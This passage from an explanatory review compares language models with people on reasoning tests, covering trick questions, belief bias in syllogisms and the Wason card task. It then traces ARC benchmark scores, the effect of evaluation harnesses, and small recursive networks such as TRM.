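The fall in tempting answers is harder to attribute to size, because OpenAI did not disclose how the ChatGPT models differed from GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, they usually wrote out their reasoning. Telling text-davinci-003 to use algebra raised its score from 5% to 28% and reduced tempting answers from 80% to 29%, but many of its attempts at algebra went wrong in other ways. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the ChatGPT models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's score fell from 95%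 to 88%, and 10% of its answers were now tempting ones.

Written reasoning therefore explains only part of the improvement. The ChatGPT models may also have learned from similar problems in training. Text-davinci-003 learned quickly from solved examples in its prompt. Two examples raised its score on the team problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its score on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%. Such gains don't require much reflection, since subtracting one from the total number of days solves every doubling problem.

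The researchers also asked 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" Text-davinci-003 answered as if the assumption were true 72% of the time, even though it gave the relevant facts correctly when asked directly. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of the questions. These questions need no arithmetic and have little in common with one another, so a simple numerical trick can't explain the improvement.

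*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) tested several models on a wider set of reasoning problems and found that most of their errors did not match known human biases. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up 21.7% of all responses. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave human-like responses, right or wrong, only 8.3% of the time.

Researchers do not appear to have published results for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 on the cognitive reflection questions. These models can still be badly wrong when they answer without reasoning first. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was made to answer a hard mathematics problem this way, and it guessed numbers between 15 and 25 when the answer was 211. Nothing suggests that people would make the same error. Testing whether the human errors persist would require giving reasoning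 models questions with a known tempting wrong answer and preventing them from reasoning first.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever both premises are true. For example:

1. All birds are things that fly.
2. All penguins are birds.
3. Therefore, all penguins are things that fly.

If every bird flies and every penguin is a bird, then every penguin must fly. The argument is therefore valid, even though its first premise and conclusion are false. The earlier argument that roses are flowers because both need water has a true conclusion but is invalid.

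People tend to judge logical arguments by whether the conclusions are believable, which psychologists call belief bias. In a classic 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether language models have the same bias in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They wrote new syllogisms and told both the models and people recruited online to assume the premises were true.

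The 2022 preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, found that people and language models both did better when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. Its regression tables imply these scores for three of the models. Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) was right 75% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 44% when they conflicted. The medium-sized PaLM 2 scored 85% and 27%. Flan-PaLM 2, a larger PaLM 2 also trained to follow instructions, scored 92% and 50%. Guessing would score 50%, so the medium-sized PaLM 2, at 27%, was largely answering according to belief.

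The larger model was more accurate but still had a gap of 42 points. People paid more attention to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as if it made them suspicious. The large PaLM 2 models and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, but Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not. Syllogisms that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even after the analysis controlled for belief and validity.

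These similarities don't show where the bias comes from. Models may copy bad arguments that people have written. Or they may learn that believable statements are more common in text, which helps them predict the next word but causes errors in logic. Lampinen and colleagues consider both possible and suggest changing the training data to find out.

### Belief bias in newer models

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer models on a different set of syllogisms. Twelve were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one. The table shows some of the results.

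| Model | Logic agrees with intuition | Logic conflicts with intuition | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 62.0% | 41.2% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.6% | 57.7% | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 80 billion | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
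| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |

The gap does not shrink steadily with size. Among the Llama models it rises, falls and rises again, though these models come from three different releases. GPT-OSS has less than a third as many parameters as the largest Llama and almost no gap. It is a reasoning model, but reasoning before answering is evidently not enough to remove the bias, since Qwen3-Next Thinking is also a reasoning model and has a gap of 28 points.

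A small gap also partly reflects high accuracy, because a model that gets almost everything right makes too few errors to show much bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no errors, far fewer than people do, but the few it made were on problems where logic conflicted with intuition, which is also where people tend to go wrong.

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines how models represent the two properties and argues that they mix them up. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a related finding from 2025, in which models had a three-stage circuit for syllogisms, but other attention heads carrying beliefs about the world interfered with it. *FregeLogic* was an entry in a 2026 competition that treated belief bias as a fault and scored systems as follows:

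score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect is how much believability changes a system's answers. A system's score equals its accuracy if it has no content effect, so a biased system scores lower than an unbiased one that is equally accurate.

### Choosing which cards to turn over

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, is hard even for people who know some logic. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards one must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back.

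The answer is D and 7, because the D might have a number other than 3 behind it and the 7 might have a D behind it. Most people choose D and 3. Turning over the 3 can't expose a violation, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Even academic mathematicians get fewer than half of such problems right.

People often do better with a familiar rule, such as that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. One should check the child who is playing and the child whose homework is unfinished. Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models both kinds of rule and asked for exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six (17%). The preprint's regressions imply these scores on a typical problem:

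| Solver | Familiar rule | Arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered quickly | 12% | 8% |
| People who took over 80 seconds | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 11% |

Like the slower people, GPT-3.5 did better when the rule was familiar, but it improved by much more. People more often made the mistake of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3, while models more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, like F. This difference in errors is less certain than the scores, because it shrank in some cases when the researchers calculated the models' preferred answers another way.

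Newer models mostly do better than people on this task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate than people in every combination of model and language except ChatGPT in Russian. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, because the task has been in textbooks for decades. But on questions about how common certain words are, the same models often showed the human bias of overestimating whatever comes to mind easily.

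### Closest to people at what size

Which model most resembles people on the trick questions depends on the measure. People gave the tempting answer 55% of the time. Of the five models in that table, text-davinci-003 came closest, at 25 points above people, and ChatGPT-4, which never gave that answer, was furthest away. But when measured by the share of correct answers, ChatGPT-3.5 was closest, at 21 points from people, and text-davinci-003 was further away than curie, whose correct answers were mostly luck.

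The result also depends on the range of sizes tested. Human errors become more common as models grow from babbage through curie to text-davinci-003, but less common in the newer ChatGPT. For reading times, the turning point comes at such a small size that almost any comparison of modern models, using their final layers, shows them becoming less human-like as they grow. A claim that models become more human-like with size therefore has to specify both the measure and the range of sizes.

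## ARC puzzles and what raised the scores of large models

Trick questions, syllogisms and Wason's cards have been in print for years, so their solutions may be in a model's training data. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that he meant to be impossible to prepare for. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. Large language models failed nearly all of these puzzles until late 2024, and the best ones now solve nearly all of them.

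### A puzzle, and two rules that fit it

Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In this invented puzzle 0 is the black background, 1 is blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 6 magenta:

```
0 2 2 0 0        0 2 2 0 0
0 2 2 0 1   →    0 2 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

2 0 0 0 3        0 0 0 0 3
2 0 0 3 3   →    0 0 0 3 3
0 0 0 0 3        0 0 0 0 3

4 0 0 6 6
0 0 0 6 0   →    ?
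0 0 0 6 6
```

In the first pair, the red square stays and the blue cell disappears. The rule might be "keep the red shape" or "keep the shape on the left". The second pair rules out both because its red shape is on the left and disappears. "Keep the biggest shape" fits both pairs, so the answer is the third grid without its yellow cell.

But keeping the shape with the higher digit also fits both pairs, and it gives the same answer because 6 is higher than 4. Someone looking at colours would not think of this rule, but a model reading digits may find it as easily as the rule about size. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which rule the model used.

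Real ARC puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with a median of three example pairs per puzzle, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets two attempts. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic, which children typically have before the age of four. They don't require language or facts about the world.

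The solver has to get every cell right, so this is another all-or-nothing score, and a result near zero could hide some ability.

### What the human scores mean

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has released three versions. Two people attempted the private puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every puzzle, but two people are too few to show how well people do in general.

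For ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, the foundation recruited members of the public with no special training. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% reflects this selection. A puzzle that two people out of ten solved would count as solved, even though the average score on it was 20%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described an AI system's 75% as well beyond human level, which makes sense only if human level means the average person's score.

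The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games, and at least two people have solved each of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. Between those years, companies trained models on more text with more computation and added post-training, but this barely raised scores on the test. Yet GPT-3 had beaten students on the digit matrices, which used only a few rules and had their cells already marked off. Each ARC puzzle, by contrast, has a new rule, and the solver must first work out which digits belong together as an object.

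In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation at answer time. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change.

The 70-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 probably came mainly from changes made after pre-training, since the two models had almost the same pre-training loss. The o3 released in 2025 may have differed from the version ARC Prize tested, but such a small difference in loss is unlikely to explain so large a gain. After pre-training, OpenAI rewarded o3 for reasoning that led to correct answers, and o3 reasoned at length before answering. Pre-training may still have been necessary, since the same rewards might have achieved little with a network as weak as GPT-3.

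The extra computation gave a much smaller gain than the change of model. A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average. Because the score was already high, the extra computation still cut the share of failed puzzles almost in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

Practice is the other possible cause. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The foundation publishes those puzzles for training, so using them was legitimate. But the human testers of ARC-AGI-2 solved puzzles without that training.

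Measuring the rise from 5% also makes it look larger than it was. During the 2024 contest for independent teams, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 went from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The leading entries used test-time training, briefly training a network further on each puzzle's example pairs before answering. So o3 was about 20 points ahead of the best earlier system, although the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

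### Trying a rule out before answering

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format but has more complex rules. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest verified score of any commercial model, 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then ran Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that made it revise its answers, which raised the score to 54% at $31 per puzzle, about 38 times the price. The model's parameters were the same, so the 23-point gain came from test-time computation and the way the program organised it.

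Chollet and colleagues call this kind of program a refinement loop. In a typical loop:

1. The model writes several candidate rules, as computer code or in plain English.
2. The program applies each rule to the first grid of every example pair.
3. It compares the results with the second grids and reports the differences to the model.
4. The model revises the rules, and the loop repeats until one of them reproduces every pair.

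The method works because an ARC puzzle's example pairs can be used to check each candidate rule. In the puzzle above, the loop would reject "keep the shape on the left", which reproduces the first pair but not the second, and accept "keep the higher digit", which reproduces both.

Models also correct themselves in their written reasoning without an outside program, but the length of that reasoning doesn't reliably indicate how much a puzzle requires. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to reason longer, used 138,000.

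Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026, according to TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 95.8% for GPT-6.2. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that they all fail the same one or two puzzles. Entries to the foundation's 2026 contest, which must run on limited computation, also passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

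The effect of size is hard to isolate in these results because each new product differed from the last in several ways. One comparison suggests that size may still matter. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, and its Inkling 2 Mini scored 49.3%. If the names reflect the number of parameters, the larger model did much better, but the two may also differ in training.

### Practice at the kind of puzzle

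The foundation keeps its test puzzles private so that models cannot memorise the answers. Chollet and colleagues now think this is not enough, because if the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones, a model trained on many public ones can become good at such puzzles without becoming better at unfamiliar problems in general. They call this overfitting on knowledge.

Their evidence is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC assigns to 3 and 6. ARC puzzles must have been in the model's training data, and it recognised the format from the arrangement of digits alone.

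Knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle, so this shows that the model had been exposed to such puzzles, but not how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues admit that they cannot measure the effect or tell whether companies trained on the puzzles deliberately. They also make the broader claim that the reasoning of current AI depends on how well its training covered the subject, and that human reasoning is not limited in this way. The second part is too strong as stated, because people also reason better about familiar material, as the card problems about homework and the believable syllogisms showed.

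A model may also reach the right grid with the wrong rule. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, each testing a particular concept. Models had to produce the grid and state their rule in words. When the grids were given as text, the best models often stated a surface shortcut, something like "keep the higher digit", and gave the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When the grids were given as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea.

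Accuracy alone would therefore make these models look more human-like on text than they were, and less capable on images than they were. One weakness of the method is that the rule a model states may not be the one it used. The same is true of people, though, so this doesn't obviously explain the difference between them and the models. The results also cover only models from 2025, and later models may rely less on shortcuts.

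### Games without instructions

If practice at the format had raised the scores, a new format should lower them. In late March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, 135 turn-based games that its staff designed by hand. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The player has to press buttons to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The levels add new complications. A model receives each screen as text, along with the level number.

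The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that every leading model at first scored below 1%. GPT-5.5, which had just scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These results would be expected if skill at ARC depended on knowing the format.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by the two models to find out what went wrong. The most common failure was noticing what a button did without working out what it was for. In a painting game, Opus learned by its fourth move that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the picture in the corner of the screen.

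The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 labeled a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder comments that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. That is plausible, but the analysis included no recordings of people for comparison.

Passing a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

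Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 more often produced the right idea and then dropped it. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Coding assistants first analysed the recordings, and people checked their findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning under the official settings, so the foundation reran it in a mode that asked for more explanation. Its behaviour in the scored games may have differed somewhat.

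### What the model could remember

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its developers looked for a reason for the low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found.

Part of the trouble was the harness, the program that passes screens to a model and moves back to the game. After each move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model would eventually have no record of how the game began.

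OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized the record when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

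These scores compare the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI puts the average tester at 48% on the same scale, so the baseline must come from a better player than average, or many testers left levels unfinished. Sol was still behind the average tester, but by 10 points instead of 35.

Forgetting may also explain why, in the recorded games from the spring, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror images and then moved on to other theories. It explains Opus's teleporting character less well, because Opus held on to a theory for too long.

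ARC Prize had kept its harness simple to make weaknesses visible and let companies' models compete on equal terms. That is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but less suitable for comparing them with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. Keeping a model's reasoning also differs from using Poetiq's program, which suited one kind of puzzle, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products.

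### The same model at 63% and at 99%

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation soon found a similar effect itself. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's next model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores are for private games, and the cost of each full run is rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

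| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Raising the reasoning effort before each move from medium to maximum added 24 points to the score with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with the effort set to "none". A model with reasoning switched off presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from its fuller record of the game.

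Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also made this comparison, later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter added another 36 points at the same reasoning effort, without changing Astra's parameters.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network of a given size lacks an ability. Large models' low scores on unfamiliar games in the spring reflected the harness as well as the models. Similarly, if a company releases a bigger model and tests it with a better memory, the higher score may have little to do with the extra parameters.

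Astra's 55-point gain over Sol with the Standard harness came from the model, but not necessarily from its size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's pre-training loss was falling unusually fast in 2026, so better pre-training is a plausible contributor. Astra may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize offers 25 of its games to the public, so practice at the format is as much a concern for the games as for the grid puzzles.

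The scoring may have made the rise look more sudden than it was, because a player has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose a game has six levels and a model has a 50% chance of finishing each level it reaches. On average, it will complete about 16% of the levels. If that chance rises to 90%, it will complete about 70%. Its success rate on a single level has not quite doubled, but its score has more than quadrupled. The real scale also counts moves, which complicates the arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for answers many tokens long.

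By November, several companies had models that scored close to 100%. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The ranking still depends on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Models that do well on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 can still score poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%.

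### Fewer moves than people

On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person ARC Prize tested. The foundation uses the number of moves to measure how efficiently a player learns. This count leaves out the thinking between moves, and a model can write thousands of tokens before it presses a button. People may well press a button to see what happens because that is quicker than working it out. Astra finished games in fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one. So it outperformed people on this measure, but probably by balancing thinking and trying things out differently than they do.

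Astra's notes are the best evidence of how it played. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for the position. One note began "L8: hub q2", which recorded the level and the direction a central piece faced, and then listed the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also wrote down which control performed each operation. Opus had failed at this step in the painting game, where it knew what two buttons did but never combined them.

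Gary Marcus, who argued in 2001 that networks need variables to follow rules, felt vindicated. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he noted that an OpenAI product was now building and using symbolic models of the world. The notes do work like variables, since "hub" can take any direction and the rules still apply. But Astra writes them as part of its output, like the code that GPT-4 used on the shuffled alphabets. People also use pencil and paper for problems they can't hold in their heads, and what they write doesn't show what form their thoughts take. For Marcus, the key question is how robust the ability is. One could test this by changing the games slightly, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they moved the blank in the digit matrices, and seeing whether Astra's scores and people's scores fall by the same amount.

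## Small networks on the same puzzles

In 2025, while most large language models were still failing ARC-AGI-2, networks with a few million parameters began to outscore some of them on both sets of grid puzzles. These small networks were trained only on puzzles, not text. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the best known of them, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters, about 1/96,000 as many as DeepSeek-R1. If a network this small can solve abstract puzzles, perhaps solving them doesn't require scale.

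### One network, used 336 times

TRM is a transformer with only two layers. It works with a puzzle grid x, its current answer y, and a working state z, a set of numbers in which it can keep intermediate results. It runs as follows:

1. The network reads the puzzle, the answer and the state, and produces a new state. It does this six times.
2. The same network reads the answer and the state, and produces a new answer.
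3. Steps 1 and 2 run three times in all, which completes one improvement step.
4. Up to 16 improvement steps follow one another, each starting from the answer and state that the last one left.

In symbols, the two operations are:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z)

The second operation leaves out the puzzle, which signals the network to revise the answer. One improvement step uses the network 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 times, so 16 steps use it 336 times. Each use passes through two layers, so the answer goes through 672 layers of computation, although training sets the weights of only two.

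Training compares the network's answer with the correct grid after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve whatever half-finished answer it receives. This repeated improvement resembles the refinement loops that raised large models' scores, except that no outside program checks the answers against the examples.

| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
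| o3-mini, high effort | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Small network answering in one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

TRM beat most of the large models in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, but Grok 4 did much better, and o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 ten months earlier. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were close to zero, and TRM's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro there was three or four puzzles out of 120.

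Jolicoeur-Martineau changed parts of TRM to see which ones mattered. These tests used very hard Sudoku puzzles, with only 1,000 for training, and a version of TRM that replaced attention with a simpler kind of layer.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Two layers, 21 uses per improvement step | 87.4% |
| Four layers, about the same total computation | 79.5% |
| Two layers, 6 uses per improvement step | 73.7% |
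| No separate working state | 71.9% |
| With attention | 74.7% |

Doubling the number of layers made the network worse, and so did running it fewer times. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such a small training set, but says she has no theory to support this. Her explanation is plausible, since extra parameters also hardly helped language models trained on only 10 million words.

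The best architecture for one kind of puzzle can fail at another, so these results may not carry over to ARC. The version without attention was the best at Sudoku, but it scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 15 percentage points below the version with attention, and solved none of the large test mazes.

### Taking the design apart

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which came out a few months before TRM, has two networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely. Its developers justified this design by comparing it to the brain. In August 2025 ARC Prize removed parts of HRM to find out what produced its score. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, training the model to refine its answer over several steps raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 19% to 39%. Replacing the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary network lowered the score only from 39.0% to 35.7%.

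HRM's hierarchy therefore added about three points, and repeated refinement added about twenty. But a network can reach the same scores without repeated refinement, so small networks don't need it to do well on these puzzles.

Mithil Vakde, an independent programmer, trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, using one gaming graphics card. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes the work. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, roughly matching TRM on both, at a cost of 67 cents. Vakde argues that nobody has run enough tests to show that recursion is what helps.

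This transformer writes its answer one cell at a time, so it also runs many times per grid and can build on what it has already written. The network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) instead treats a puzzle as an image to turn into another image, so it doesn't build its answer cell by cell. It is a standard vision transformer with 18 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, and it scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Combining it with a U-Net, another kind of image network, raised the score to 60.4%. Repeated refinement evidently helped HRM a great deal, but other designs can solve many of the puzzles without it.

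Going from four layers to eight was also among the changes that most raised the score of Vakde's network, whereas going from two to four had hurt TRM at Sudoku. Later recursive networks have gained from size as well. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% on the two ARC sets with a network much like TRM. It cites 53.8% and 16.0% for another design, URM, which has twice as many blocks of layers and trained for twice as long. *One Step Forward and K Steps Back*, which trains a recursive network to repair answers with noise added to them, found that performance kept improving with more parameters and more data. "Less is more" seems to hold for TRM on scarce data, but not for small networks in general.

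### Variants, labels and training on the test puzzles

HRM, TRM and Vakde's transformer share some less obvious features that may explain more of their success than the loop does. The first is that they train on many altered copies of each puzzle. TRM uses about 1,000 variants of each ARC puzzle, made by rotating or reflecting the grids, moving their contents, and swapping colours. At test time it answers all the variants of a puzzle, and a program reverses the alterations in the answers and picks the most common one.

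The variants build in assumptions that people bring to the puzzles. In the invented puzzle about keeping the biggest shape, the rule "keep the higher digit" fitted both examples. Swapping red (2) and blue (1) throughout makes the big shape in the first example 1 and the small one 2, so only the rule about size still fits. Training on many such variants strongly pushes a network to ignore the particular digits, but that pressure comes from the programmer's choice of variants.

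The second shared feature is a label for each puzzle, called an embedding. In TRM, the label is a list of 512 numbers. When TRM answers, its only inputs are this label and the grid to transform, not the example pairs. Training adjusts the label, along with the network's weights, until the network turns each example's first grid into its second, so the label comes to carry information about the rule. Each variant needs its own label, because a quarter turn can change a rule such as "shapes fall to the bottom" into "shapes move to the left".

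These labels complicate the claim that TRM has 7 million parameters. Vakde calls the figure misleading because training also adjusts more than 100 million numbers in the labels. For ARC-AGI-1, *Less is More* describes training on 800 puzzles and 160 similar ones from another collection, with up to 1,000 variants of each. At 512 numbers per variant, the labels would contain up to about 490 million numbers. However, the network uses only one label at a time, and everything it applies to more than one puzzle has to fit into the 7 million weights. TRM therefore has a small network for reasoning and a fairly large store of what it learned about each puzzle.

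The third is test-time training, in which the solver changes its weights after it receives the test puzzles. For a network that does read examples, a common method is to hide one pair at a time. Given pairs A, B and C, the network is trained to predict C from A and B, then B from A and C, then A from B and C, before it attempts the real question. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a 2024 contest entry that used a similar method and scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its network was a language model that had already been trained on text.

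TRM and Vakde's transformer train on the examples of all the test puzzles together. Some critics called this training on the test. The charge is wrong in its usual sense, because the answers stay hidden and every solver is allowed to study the examples. But a person meets the puzzles one by one, and it makes a large difference whether the network does too. Vakde removed parts of the transformer in turn:

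| Version of Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Full version | 44% |
| No label for each puzzle | 24% |
| Cell positions numbered in one long line | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The full version of the network receives each cell's row and column, and it scored 20 points higher than a version that receives only the cell's place in one long line. In that line, the cell below another is ten places later if the grid is ten cells wide and twelve places later if it is twelve wide, so the network has to learn what "below" means for every width. The 20% in the last row matches an earlier result from CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, learns from a single puzzle at a time, and scored the same on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. More than half of the transformer's 44% therefore depended on other puzzles of the same kind.

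On ARC-AGI-1, the right data, a good way of presenting the grids and training on the examples can together replace billions of parameters. It would be a mistake to extend this result to reasoning in general, because TRM needs separate training for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and can't process a letter-string analogy or a syllogism. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than TRM on ARC, but it wasn't designed for grid puzzles. Similarly, a pocket calculator outperforms GPT-3 at multiplication. This shows that multiplication doesn't need 175 billion parameters, but it is little evidence of what a single system needs to multiply, translate and draw syntax trees.

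### A solver with no network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger went further and left out the neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second. For the puzzle about the biggest shape, "find the shapes and keep the largest" is a short program. A list of every cell in every answer would also reproduce the examples, but it is much longer, so AlexNot would select the shorter program. Its evolutionary search alters promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, guide the search towards likely candidates.

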